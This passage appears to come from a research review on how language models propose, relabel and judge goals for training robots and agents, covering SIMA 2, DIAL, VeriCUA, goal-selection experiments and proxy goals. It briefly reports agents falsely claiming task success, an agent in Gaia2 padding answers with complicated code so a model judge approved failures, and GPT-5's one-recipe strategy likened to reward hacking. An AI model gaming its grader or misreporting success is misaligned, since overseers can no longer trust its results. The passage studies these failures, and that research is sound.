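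The loop in SIMA 2, which does train a network, could have this problem. Gemini sets tasks, and a separate Gemini-based reward model scores videos of the attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. The task setter can use these scores to focus on weak skills. If the reward model gives high scores to an agent that always goes to the usual place, the scores won't prompt the task setter to schedule more practice with the object somewhere else. The researchers adjusted the scoring prompt to agree with human preferences on a small set of videos, which should remove errors that are common in those videos but not errors that appear only in rare situations.

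### Checks that use other evidence

A judge can be made more independent of the agent by giving it different evidence as well as by using a different model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge adds most when it reads evidence that the agent did not use. For example, if a robot relies on a camera, its judge could read the tray's coordinates from the simulator. The coordinates would show whether the tray had moved, even if the robot and the judge used the same model.

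Work on agents that operate computers supports this. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of checking whether an agent had completed a task, using the benchmarks' own tests as the reference. The agent and all three judges ran on the same Gemini model. One judge looked at the agent's recorded screens, and another wrote a script to inspect the application. The third, which had access to files, databases and the screen, explored the application before choosing what to check. The table gives the share of failed attempts that each judge accepted as successes.

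| Type of task | Recorded screens | Script | Exploring judge | Cases the exploring judge decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android phone | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| Desktop computer | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| Scientific software | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

The exploring judge accepted at most half as many failures as the judge that looked at recorded screens. Part of this reduction came from letting the judge decline to decide, which the researchers counted as a rejection. In training, if an agent gets no reward whenever the judge is unsure, goals that are hard to verify will drop out of the rewarded goal set, just as building dropped out of Voyager's.

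The scripts did little better than judging success from the screen, and on phone tasks they counted slightly more failed attempts as successes. Writing a check in code doesn't make it independent if the same model decides what the code should examine, and here the model decided without first inspecting the application. Some scripts checked the wrong place. OMNI-EPIC had a similar fault when its code counted touching a piece of debris as picking it up.

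More information doesn't help if the judge fails to use it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether language models could distinguish agents' false claims of success from true ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, no judge scored above 0.65 on one benchmark, even with a full specification of the correct outcome. On another benchmark, GPT-4o reached at most 0.54, while a purpose-built detector scored 0.95 on the same records. The records contained the evidence, but the judges seem to have relied on surface signs of completion that made the failures look like successes. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) found that models from more than 13 families strongly tended to approve agents' behaviour, on tasks that included robotics.

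It also matters when the judge decides what counts as success. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that a model that wrote its criteria and scored the attempt in a single step tended to fit the criteria to what the agent had done. They therefore had the model write the criteria from the task alone, before it saw the attempt. Together with other changes, such as checking every screenshot against each criterion, this reduced false acceptances to between 1% and 8%, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two earlier judges. Those judges were designed around older models, which may explain some of the difference. LMA3's relabeler can't do this because it has to see the behaviour first, but LMA3's reward function could write a test for each goal before reading the episode.

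A judge model from another company may overlook different things. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the mistakes Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made when checking agents' work against written criteria. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. This is encouraging for judging, but people or models had already written the criteria, so the comparison doesn't show whether the three models would overlook the same goals when proposing them.

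Training can also make an initially accurate judge less reliable, because the agent is rewarded for whatever the judge accepts. *Gaia2* (2026) describes reinforcement learning experiments in which an agent learned to fill its answers with complicated code, which led the model judge to approve failures until the researchers added another check. An error rate measured before training, or on ordinary behaviour, may therefore underestimate the judge's mistakes during training.

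The SIMA 2 researchers measured both Gemini's scores and progress through the game when they tested their agent in a survival game it had not seen in its earlier training. The agent initially succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and after training on its own attempts it passed all of them. The same Gemini-based reward model gave both the training scores and the final scores, so some of the improvement may be behaviour that satisfies the judge without completing the task. The researchers then gave instructions by hand to an agent trained on Gemini's tasks, and it advanced much further through the game than before, building a shelter within an hour. Progress in the game doesn't depend on Gemini's judgement, so this is better evidence of real skill. It is still only evidence of competence, because the researchers did not test the agent in situations where pursuing the intended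 goal and pursuing a likely proxy would lead to different behaviour.

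## What can new labels on recorded behaviour add?

In DIAL, a robot learns by imitating 80,000 recorded demonstrations, without practice or reward. Xiao and colleagues used a vision-language model to add new instructions to these demonstrations. Because this changes the goal set but not the recorded movements, it is a good test of what new descriptions can do by themselves.

### How DIAL labels a demonstration

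The vision-language model is CLIP, which turns images and sentences into vectors that are close together when the two match. The process has five steps:

1. Crowd workers see the first and last camera frames of 2,800 demonstrations and write how they would tell a robot to get from one to the other. Each demonstration gets two descriptions, which makes 5,600 labelled examples.
2. The researchers fine-tune CLIP on these examples, so that it learns which description belongs to which pair of frames.
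3. They collect 18,719 candidate instructions, about half from crowd workers and half from GPT-3. The prompt encourages GPT-3 to make up details, such as a vase beside the orange that the robot should pick up.
4. CLIP compares every candidate with the first and last frames of all 80,000 demonstrations, and DIAL keeps the best matches.
5. A policy learns by imitation from the original commands, the crowd workers' descriptions and the new labels.

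Xiao and colleagues tried two ways of choosing matches in step 4. Top-k selection keeps the k best candidates for every demonstration, however poor they are. Minimum-probability selection first converts the similarity s(l) between a demonstration and each candidate l into a probability,

P(l) = exp(s(l)/τ) / Σ exp(s(l′)/τ),

where the sum runs over all candidates l′ and τ sets how strongly the best matches dominate. It then keeps every candidate with a probability of at least p. Because the probabilities add up to 1, a threshold of p = 0.2 allows at most five labels per demonstration.

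DIAL can also leave a demonstration with no new label, either because nothing on the list fits well or because too many entries do. At a threshold of p = 0.2, it would discard all of six equally good paraphrases, since each would have a probability of at most 1/6. DIAL produced 38,516 labels at this threshold, so more than half of the demonstrations got none.

### Do the labels have to match the images?

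The researchers tested their policies in 80 trials on 60 instructions that were not in the training data. The policy trained with DIAL's labels succeeded in 60.0% of trials, compared with 42.5% for a policy trained on the same demonstrations without those labels. On the 34 instructions that mentioned positions, such as "pick the left fruit", success rose from 46.0% to 68.0%. On the ten instructions with new concepts, such as moving a bag away from other objects, it doubled from 15.4% to 30.8%, but these percentages represent only 2 and 4 successes in 13 trials.

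Rewording the instructions without looking at the images made the policy worse. Success fell to 30.0% when GPT-3 proposed the alternatives, and to 27.5% with synonyms from a fixed list, perhaps partly because the list offered "chalice" and "half dome" for "bowl". Even an accurate synonym for "can" adds no information about which of two cans the person steering the robot had picked up.

DIAL's labels were often wrong too. The table shows their accuracy, as judged by human raters, under each selection rule. The fourth column is a rough estimate that assumes every training example counts equally and all the original labels are correct.

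| Selection rule | New labels | Accurate | Wrong labels as share of all training examples | Success on new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1 | 80,000 | 68.0% | 15% | 50.0% |
| Best 3 | 240,000 | 65.3% | 26% | 48.8% |
| Best 10 | 800,000 | 57.0% | 39% | 35.0% |
| Probability at least 0.1 | 128,422 | 61.9% | 23% | 40.0% |
| Probability at least 0.2 | 38,516 | 68.8% | 10% | 60.0% |
| Probability at least 0.3 | 17,013 | 76.0% | 4% | 56.3% |

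The set of 800,000 labels contained about 17 times as many correct labels as the set of 38,516, but the policy trained on the larger set did far worse. The share of wrong labels in the whole training mix seems to matter more than the number of correct ones. With 80 trials per policy, the gap between 60.0% and 56.3% could easily be due to chance.

The human descriptions also remained important. Without them in the policy's training data, DIAL's labels raised success only from 33.8% to 36.7%.

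### Why the robot learned left and right

When a scene contained several similar objects, the baseline policies did not respond to the words "left" and "right", and either repeated the same movement or reached for an object at random. The policy trained with DIAL's labels picked the left, middle or right can as instructed, starting from the same scene each time.

The original commands named objects but not positions. If there were two coke cans on the counter, "pick coke can" was a correct description whichever one the person chose. The recordings therefore included movements toward each can, but the policy could not learn from the commands when to make each movement.

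Information theory makes this precise. Let o be what the robot sees, ℓ its instruction and a its action. The conditional mutual information I(a; ℓ | o) measures how much the instruction reveals about the action beyond what the scene already shows. It can't exceed the uncertainty about either one:

I(a; ℓ | o) ≤ H(ℓ | o) and I(a; ℓ | o) ≤ H(a | o),

where H is the entropy, in bits. In Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, the first limit explains why robot policies ignore language: if the scene gives away the instruction, H(ℓ | o) is close to zero. In their experiments, a policy trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of attempts at 24 simulated tabletop tasks, barely less than the 47.8% of a policy trained with them.

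The second limit matters more for relabeling. Suppose the robot picks the left can in half of the recordings and the right can in the other half, so that H(a | o) is 1 bit. The label "pick coke can" gives no information about which can the robot picks, while "pick the left can" and "pick the right can" provide the full bit. New labels can increase H(ℓ | o), but they can't change H(a | o), because the actions are already recorded.

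### An apple that is always on the left

Suppose 1,000 recordings show an apple on the left of a counter and a sponge on the right, and the robot picks up the apple every time. A relabeler could truthfully write "pick up the apple", "lift the red fruit" or "take the object on the left".

Three policies can make identical movements in every recording even though one looks for the apple, another goes left whenever it is told to fetch the apple, and a third always does what is usual in this scene. Imitation learning scores a policy by how well it reproduces the recorded movements, so all three get the same score under any set of true labels. Adding paraphrases of the labels would not separate them, because H(a | o) is zero here, meaning that the observation already determines the action.

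As with the tray, adding 1,000 recordings of the robot picking up the sponge would expose only the policy that ignores its instructions. The dataset would also need recordings with the apple somewhere else to expose the policy that goes left when told to get the apple.

Suppose there are ten such recordings, with the apple on the right. If they are labelled "pick up the apple", the policy that goes left makes the wrong movement in all ten. If they are labelled "take the object on the right", the policy can follow the label correctly and still go left when told to pick up the apple. A relabeler can therefore remove the information that would correct the policy by leaving out the object's name. DIAL reduces this risk by also keeping the original commands, which name the object. But ten recordings in 2,010 may still be too few to change what the policy learns.

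Robots do make this kind of mistake. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes policies whose training data paired the word "red" with a downward movement. When the researchers moved the red object to the top, the word still triggered the downward movement.

One way to overcome the second limit is to add new actions along with the labels. In *CAST*, Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) first had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe recorded journeys of wheeled robots. A policy trained on these descriptions moved around well but largely ignored its instructions. The researchers then had Gemini identify other things the robot could have done at various points, such as turning left towards a door instead of right into a hallway. A simpler policy, which followed only commands like "turn left", generated the movements for these alternatives.

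Adding these alternatives roughly doubled the success rate, both in navigation and for a robot arm when there were distracting objects on the table. It did so even though the labels were noisy, with human judges rating only about 60% of the descriptions and 70% of the alternatives as correct.

In the apple example, this method could add movements towards the sponge and so teach the robot to follow instructions. It would not change where the apple appears, because it generates new actions but no new images.

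### What two frames and a fixed list leave out

CLIP and the crowd workers received only the first and last frames of each demonstration. If a robot wipes a can with a sponge and puts both back, the two frames could look the same as if it had done nothing. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that DIAL therefore misses skills that depend on the order of events or on how the robot carries out a task. It would miss a goal such as "carry the cup without tilting it".

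A few more frames don't necessarily fix this. *InstructVLA* (2025) reports that GPT-4o often misinterpreted a robot's behaviour from three images, and in one case reversed the order of events. GPT-4o did much better when it also received the human-written instruction. Including the instruction is reasonable when labelling successful demonstrations, but it makes the new labels depend on the old ones.

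DIAL also can't attach an instruction that is not on its list of 18,719 candidates, and CLIP selected only 3,675 of those for the goal set. About 86% of the selected instructions came from crowd workers, although GPT-3 had supplied half of the list. The researchers suggest that this is because they fine-tuned CLIP only on crowd workers' descriptions. They also credited the crowd workers with any instruction that both sources had written.

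The test shares some of these gaps. Its 60 instructions came from GPT-3 and from a new group of crowd workers. The researchers removed only those that matched an instruction in the training data word for word, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. Two of the ten instructions in the new-concepts group, about cleaning an apple and a coke can with a sponge, appear word for word among the examples in the prompt used to generate test tasks with GPT-3.

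This doesn't invalidate the comparison between policies, since all were tested on the same instructions. But a kind of instruction that neither GPT-3 nor a crowd worker would think of is probably missing from both the training labels and the test, so we can learn little about coverage from the 60.0% success rate. The mix of test instructions also affects the result, since more than half concern positions, where DIAL helped most.

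### Relabeling with newer models

Newer models can watch a whole video and write their own labels instead of choosing from a fixed list, but the number of different labels is still a poor measure of what they add. *MolmoAct2* (2026) used a vision-language model to relabel large robot datasets, which increased the number of distinct instructions from 71,121 to 146,485. The researchers varied the wording by asking for instructions of randomly chosen lengths, so some of the new labels presumably express an old goal in more or fewer words.

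Labels that describe shorter pieces of behaviour add more. Kim, Trevithick and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, labelled the same demonstrations at three levels, from the complete task down to single movements such as grasping an apple, with several phrasings at each level. Policies trained on all of these labels performed best on long tasks in which the instruction kept changing.

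The benefit is smaller when a robot has to combine familiar pieces in a new setting. *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (Kuramshin, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide 570 simulated demonstrations into labelled steps, then tested the trained policies on familiar instructions in scenes where those instructions had never occurred. With the stronger of two policies, relabelling raised success on single goals from 28% to 34%, a difference well within the margin of error. When an instruction contained two goals, the policy trained on the new labels never achieved both, while the original policy did 7% of the time.

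These methods all use a fixed set of recordings. Relabeling can do more while a robot is still learning, because changing the policy also changes what the robot does next. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a robot make a group of attempts at each instruction. When fewer than 80% of the group succeeded, a vision-language model used one failed attempt to write an instruction for what the robot had actually done. The model then scored every attempt in the group against the new instruction, and the policy trained on both the original and new instructions.

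With relabeling, a real robot arm's success rate at putting a green container in a bowl rose from 0% to 56% in 160 attempts. The same learning method without relabeling reached 22%. At first, the robot often grabbed a roll of tape regardless of the instruction. Ordinary training treated this only as a failure, while relabeling also taught the robot that the movement matched the instruction "pick up the tape".

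The new instructions had to match the recorded behaviour. In a simulated task, a robot trained this way closed a microwave in 94% of attempts. When the researchers shuffled the new instructions between groups of attempts but kept the movements and rewards the same, success fell to zero. This is good evidence that relabeling can weaken the tendency to ignore instructions. Preliminary results suggest that it also helps when objects are not in their usual places, but in those experiments the researchers had moved the objects themselves.

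The relabeler's prompt itself limits which goals can enter the goal set. Behaviour counts as interesting only if the gripper touches an object, and anything else is labelled "Nothing". A robot that successfully kept its arm away from a hot pan would get no new goal for it. The prompt also calls for short, generic names, so a black bowl becomes a "bowl", which could erase the difference between two bowls in the same scene. The "Nothing" option does have a purpose, since removing it made learning slower.

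*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) tested whether relabeling reaches new kinds of goals for web agents. One language model read the text records of 3,000 failed attempts at web tasks and wrote a goal that each had achieved, and a model from another company checked the result. Human raters judged 97.1% of a sample of the accepted goals to be valid. A small language model trained on both successful attempts and these relabeled ones completed 26.5% of tasks it had not trained on, compared with 17.8% when trained on successful attempts alone.

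Ding then sorted the goals into 18 types of task. The successful attempts covered 11 types, and the relabeled failures covered the same 11 plus three rarer ones, such as comparing items within a price range. Neither group covered the other four. The relabeler's instructions may also add a bias, because they required each goal to read like a natural request from a user. An odd goal that exposed a proxy could fail that requirement even if the agent had achieved the goal.

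Repeating the process brought diminishing returns. Two more rounds of collecting and relabeling new failures raised the success rate only from 26.5% to 28.2%, and the share of failures that could be relabeled fell each time. Ding attributes this to the agent's improvement, which left harder failures that were less useful as examples of anything else.

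## Do language models choose the goals people would choose?

ELLM favors common-sense goals, OMNI favors goals that humans would find interesting, and AgentHER requires goals that sound like natural requests. All three assume that a language model can identify the goals people would choose. Two studies tested this assumption by giving people and models the same free choice. Most of the models chose differently from people, although one came fairly close.

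### A potion game with six goals

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, used a game about brewing potions. Each trial has three steps:

1. The player chooses one of six potions to make.
2. The player picks two or four ingredients in order, depending on the potion.
3. The flask fills if the recipe is right and stays empty if it is wrong.

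The recipes never change, but the player has to find them by trial and error. Some recipes share a hidden structure, so solving one potion can help with another. After 12 practice trials with assigned potions, the player chooses which potion to attempt in each of 144 trials. The player then takes a surprise test that covers every potion four times, along with two new ones whose recipes follow from the others. Players earned nothing extra for learning recipes and did not know about the test, so those who tried to learn them all did so largely for their own reasons.

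The researchers compared 175 people from an earlier experiment with 50 runs of each of five models. The models played a text version and could read the full history of their own trials. One model, Centaur, was fine-tuned on psychology experiments to predict human behaviour. The table gives averages.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
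| Correct recipes in free choice | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Correct recipes in the surprise test (original six potions) | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Chose a two-ingredient potion | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
| Chose the same potion as before | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Effective number of goals | 5.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.1 |

The last row shows the study's entropy figures, converted with the formula that Colas and colleagues used for LMA3, in the limit where q approaches 1. The converted value would be 6 for a player who chose all the potions equally often and 1 for a player who always chose the same one.

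GPT-5 did well during free choice because it found one recipe and kept using it. In at least half of its runs, it chose the same potion in all 144 trials. Its median test score was 17%, which is the score of a player who knows one recipe and gets the other five wrong. Molinaro and colleagues compare this behavior to reward hacking, but the prompt never told the models to learn every recipe. The people did not know about the test either, yet they typically spread their attempts over nearly all the potions.

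Claude also stuck to one potion, usually without finding its recipe. In all 50 runs, the potion it chose most often was the first on the list. This probably explains its score for two-ingredient potions, which matches the human average even though Claude chose them almost always in some runs and almost never in others. In the one version of the game that the researchers print in full, four of the six potions need two ingredients, so choosing at random would give a score of 67%. Only GPT-5 and Qwen clearly favoured the easier potions.

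The researchers report that most models favoured the first option, but their tests support this for fewer models. Only Claude's and Centaur's favourites were significantly nearer the top of the list than people's. Qwen's were nearer the bottom, and the typical positions of GPT-5's and Gemini's favourites did not differ significantly from people's.

Gemini is the main exception to the overall result. It repeated potions and chose easy ones about as often as people did, and it was the only model that cycled through the potions similarly to people. It still spread its choices somewhat less evenly than people did.

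Different runs of the same model also tended to end with similar results. The standard deviation of the test scores was between 3 and 12 percentage points for the models, compared with 32 for people. But success during free choice varied more between runs of GPT-5 and Qwen than between people. When the researchers combined all the measures, every model's runs were further from the most similar person than people were from one another. Gemini resembled the average participant on several measures but did not closely resemble any individual.

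### Can a better prompt make the choices more human?

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the main experiment, so Molinaro and colleagues also asked three models to reason in up to 100 words before each choice. GPT-5 became even more repetitive, choosing the same potion as before in 98% of trials. Qwen's effective number of goals rose only to about 2. Gemini's rose to 5.5, slightly above the human figure, and Gemini now repeated potions less often than people did.

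Telling the models to act like university students taking part in a study had little effect on GPT-5 or Qwen. Renaming the potions as acrobatic moves or nonsense words did not make the models choose like people either, although Claude found many more correct sequences in the acrobatic version.

People had played the game on a screen rather than in text, so the researchers also had GPT-5.4, set to medium reasoning, play it through a web browser. It repeated its previous choice in 84% of trials, chose two-ingredient potions in 93% and scored 18% on the test. Unlike GPT-5, it often kept repeating a recipe that had failed. These results suggest that the text format was not the only reason for the gap between models and people.

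A more important limitation is that the potion game's prompt included no request for variety. The prompts in Voyager and OMNI describe what the agent can already do and request something new or interesting. The game shows what models choose by default, and a goal proposer with a good prompt could do much better.

### Passing the time in a living room

Lu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had people and GPT-4o invent goals instead of choosing from a list. They showed 176 people the names of 25 or 32 objects in an imaginary living room and asked them to use the objects to pass the time. Some lists included another person, and others included a mannequin. Participants had to invent at least three tasks and describe the set-up, the goal and a way of keeping score for each. They produced 575 tasks.

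GPT-4o did the same exercise, producing 568 tasks from the instructions alone and 575 when it also received the psychological profile of one participant at a time, including personal values and thinking style. A program then grouped all the tasks by meaning into three themes: physical activities and sports, relaxation and household activities, and mental and artistic activities.

| | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with profiles |
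|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation and household tasks | 32% | 3% | 5% |
| Tasks about playing the kalimba, a small instrument | 1% | 13% | 11% |
| Tasks for several players, when another person was present | 58% | 29% | 24% |

When GPT-4o had profiles of the people it was imitating, 74% of its tasks were mental or artistic. Everyday physical tasks that used hangers or a treadmill almost disappeared. The profiles barely changed the themes, and the share of social tasks was slightly lower with them. They should have helped if GPT-4o only lacked information about those people.

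Another 75 people rated the tasks without knowing who or what had written them. They judged GPT-4o's tasks to need more thought and less physical effort than people's tasks, with less use of the arms and lower body but about as much of the hands. They also rated GPT-4o's tasks as more novel and more fun. This comparison may favour GPT-4o a little, because the raters saw only its first task for each profile but all the tasks people had written, including any weaker later ideas.

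"Human interest" is a problematic standard because a model that had learned exactly what people rate as fun would still propose different goals from those people choose. One group of people preferred GPT-4o's tasks when rating them, but when another group invented their own, almost a third involved relaxation or the household.

Lu and colleagues suggest two causes: a language model has no experience of a body, and training on human ratings rewards answers that sound engaging. They tested neither, and they used only one model, which is now old, and one kind of room.

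### Agents left to set their own tasks

Agents without an assigned task often choose familiar ones. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, a small model, Qwen3-4B, chose its own tasks and could read and write files on a computer. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs for recognizing square numbers. The researchers point out that such exercises are common in training data.

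Some of the repetition occurred because the agent sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task and then set itself the same one again. The tasks were most varied when the prompt told it to record each task, the actions it took and the outcome. The agent explored its environment only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then often reread the same files. These are observations of one small model without measurements, but they suggest that record-keeping can fix part of the problem.

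Some stronger models default to one kind of activity. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told six models that they could do what they wanted and ran each three times. GPT-5 and o3 started a structured project in every run, such as designing an algorithm based on ant colonies. Claude Opus 4.1 reflected on its own nature in every run. The other three models varied. The agents could only store notes and message a person, which left little to do except write, and Szeider used settings that keep a model's output fairly predictable. The results are therefore better evidence of consistent defaults than of limits on what the models could choose.

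In the AI Village project, agents based on different models work on computers for hours a day. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) describes the goals they chose for themselves as "wildly diverse". These included generative art, news digests and a bot that posts pictures from NASA. Nobody compared these goals with ones people would have chosen in the same position.

Exploration matters because a proposer that learns about its surroundings only through the agent can't suggest moving a tray the agent has never found. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured exploration separately from task success. They placed agents in three text-based worlds (a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game) and told them to discover as much as they could within 100 steps. They scored coverage against a list of things to discover, such as locations, objects and ways of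 using them.

Unlike the diversity measures for OMNI-EPIC and LMA3, this score uses a list that does not depend on what the agent did. Qwen3-4B covered 28.5% of the items on average, and 18.8% after reinforcement learning that rewarded only task completion. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 22.2% to 12.6%.

Some language models scored higher without special training. GPT-4.1 covered 49.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5%. Training can also reverse the decline. When Ye and colleagues mixed in some practice that rewarded coverage, Qwen3-4B explored more and completed 77.2% of its assigned tasks, compared with 73.9% after training on tasks alone.

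The researchers also tested agents in versions of the household with moved objects, added distractions and changed rules for using objects. Agents trained only on tasks did much worse in these versions, while the performance of those that had also practised exploring fell less. A similar test could reveal a proxy goal based on location, but the researchers measured success rather than which goal the agents pursued. In a separate analysis of failed attempts, 63.4% of the actions of agents trained only on tasks were repeats, compared with 24.9% for agents that had practised exploring. Some agents may therefore have failed because they got stuck, rather than because they competently pursued the wrong goal.

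Narrow training can also make an agent try fewer approaches to the same task. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model on a wide range of computer tasks and another on a narrow range involving everyday apps. On app tasks, the narrowly trained copy succeeded more often on a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%), but over ten attempts it solved fewer of the tasks at least once (65.8% against 69.0%).

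The researchers also put complete solutions where the agents would find them. In the app tasks, every model they tested saw a description of the solution command in over 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%. They interpret this as a lack of curiosity, although an agent trained not to cheat might also avoid using it.

If a goal proposer learns from the agent's own behaviour, this narrowing could reinforce itself. An agent trained on a narrow goal set may explore less, which would give a relabeler like LMA3's fewer unusual events to turn into goals, so the next goal set would be even narrower. None of these studies ran such a loop.

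Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that even varied behaviour isn't the same as investigation. They define a curious agent as one that predicts how its environment will respond, chooses actions that should improve those predictions and keeps what it learns. Voyager stores new programs but has no component that scores its predictions, so it can't choose a task in order to answer a question about its environment. A proposer that was curious in this sense might suggest moving the tray, even if that looked like a dull task, to test whether the robot had learned to find the tray or just the left end of the counter.

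### When human choices are the wrong standard

Neither Molinaro and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues trained an agent on the goals they collected. Their results show that models and people choose goals differently, but not that an agent trained on people's choices would be better.

Human-like goal selection is not always desirable, as Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge. In a second experiment, they used a game in which the player fills a net with one kind of seafood. Switching to another kind empties the net but can still be worthwhile when better offers come along. People tend to stick with their first choice for too long. Gemini and Qwen did so to about the same degree, GPT-5 did so more, and Claude switched in only 10 of 40 runs. Centaur switched too readily. The best player would have had no bias, so a model that matches people in this game makes the same mistake they do.

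Whether human choice is a good standard depends on what the goal set is for. If it is meant to let a household robot practise what its owners will ask of it, a proposer that rarely suggests housework has a serious fault. If it is meant to rule out proxy goals, it has to include situations where pursuing the proxy and pursuing the intended goal lead to different behaviour, and people are not known to be especially good at providing these. People put the coin at the end of every CoinRun training level, and the people steering DIAL's robot used commands that did not specify which can. A model that imitated human choices perfectly would leave the same gaps.

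### Which biases could hide a proxy goal?

If a proposer gave the same goal every time, as GPT-5 did in the potion game, an agent could ignore its instructions without losing any reward. Repetition does less to hide a proxy based on location, because even a single goal can expose it if the tray moves between episodes. Ordinary code can prevent repetition, as in LMA3's early phase, which draws old goals at random.

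A preference for the first option is harmless if a program shuffles the list each time. It could do harm if the order is fixed, because whoever writes the list will probably put the usual arrangement first and the unusual ones further down. But shuffling doesn't stop a model from repeating its choice. In the seafood game, the offers appeared in a new order on every trial, and Claude still kept choosing the same animal.

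A proposer that prefers easy goals could leave out situations that distinguish a proxy from the intended goal, even when those situations aren't difficult in themselves. For example, a robot that has learned the tray proxy would have a poor record on tasks where the tray has been moved. If the proposer reads this record, it would stop suggesting those tasks because they look hard.

Newer models may lean the other way. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and behaviour, Anthropic describes giving its models pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600 and asking them to complete whichever they preferred. Of the models tested, Mythos Preview had the strongest preference for difficult tasks. It tended to avoid simple, well-defined ones, and in one example it chose to develop an art experience about an animal's senses rather than a cheap water filter. This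 preference could help with distinguishing situations that are hard, but a model that has it might also avoid proposing simple, well-defined goals such as "put the cup on the tray at the right end of the counter".

The goals a model chooses may depend as much on the question it is asked as on its preferences. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview which tasks were most helpful, its ranking correlated at only 0.48 with its ranking by preference. The model was also choosing tasks for itself, and might choose differently for a robot in training.

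GPT-4o's lean towards mental and artistic tasks matters mainly because it leaves fewer household tasks. Suppose that only household tasks move the tray, and that one in twenty of them does. If the goals had the same mix of themes as the tasks people wrote, the tray would move in 1.6% of episodes, compared with 0.25% for the mix that GPT-4o produced from profiles. If training stops within 0.01 of the best average return and the proxy earns nothing when the tray has moved, training would rule out the proxy at 1.6% but not at 0.25%.

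The songs and poems themselves do little harm. A kitchen robot can't practise them, and if the system discards them, household tasks make up a larger share of the remaining goals. Prompting the model for tasks a robot arm can do would presumably remove most of this bias, though neither study tried it.

The shortage of social tasks could hide proxy goals that involve other people. The mistake made by Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent became apparent only when the bot it was following went the wrong way. A household robot could learn to copy whatever a person in the kitchen is doing. Tasks in which the robot works alone or the person always does the right thing would not penalize that habit.

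## Do more samples, other models or a trained proposer fill the gaps?

If a language model never suggests moving the tray, the simplest remedies are to ask it for more goals, ask other models too, or train a model to write better tasks. All three can add variety to a goal set, but a more varied set doesn't necessarily have a larger share of distinguishing situations, α.

### Drawing more goals

Suppose a model suggests moving the tray with probability p each time, regardless of its earlier answers. The chance of at least one such goal in n draws is

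1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model proposes a goal with probability p = 0.0001 on each independent draw, the goal has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 draws, and it takes about 30,000 draws to raise that chance to 95%. If p = 0, the goal never appears. It is hard to tell from a sample whether a missing goal is rare or impossible for the model to propose, since even a goal with p = 0.003 would be missing from 1,000 draws about 5% of the time.

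The expected share of such goals is p no matter how many the model writes, so finding the goal once isn't enough either. A million draws would contain about 100 goals that move the tray, but α would still be 0.0001. Training in the mazes needed a share between 1% and 10% under random sampling. More draws therefore help mainly if another method, such as regret-based search, then makes the rare goal more frequent.

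Removing duplicates can do this too. Codex suggested only 51 distinct actions for ELLM. If an agent practises 51 distinct goals equally often, a goal that the model suggested once gets about 2% of the practice. But a program has to recognize the duplicates. If each of the other 50 goals remains in the set in 100 wordings, the rare goal's share falls to 0.02%.

A prompt can list earlier goals and ask for something different, so the draws don't have to be independent. OMNI-EPIC's archive does roughly this. A cruder method is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* with a model that wrote maths problems. At temperatures of 1.5 or more, the model could not produce enough valid problems to fill a batch.

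### Do other models have other gaps?

Mixing models helps only if their gaps differ. If three models each independently miss a random 10% of the relevant goals, only about 0.1% will be missing from all three lists, but if they all miss the same 10%, the combined list will miss it too. Mixing also dilutes rare goals. If one model in five proposes moving the tray in 2% of its goals and the others never do, α for the mixture is 0.4%, which is below the α needed in any of the mazes.

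Most of the evidence on similarity between models concerns general text, such as metaphors and slogans, rather than training goals. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests from chatbot users 50 times. They converted the answers into vectors and measured their cosine similarity. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity between the model's own answers was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may therefore add little diversity.

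Their reference point was the similarity between answers to different requests, which was 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that this reference point is too low, because two answers to the same request share a topic, vocabulary and format even when their ideas differ. They sorted answers from 43 of the original study's models by idea in two ways. The median similarity between answers that expressed different ideas was 0.70 with one method and 0.72 with the other.

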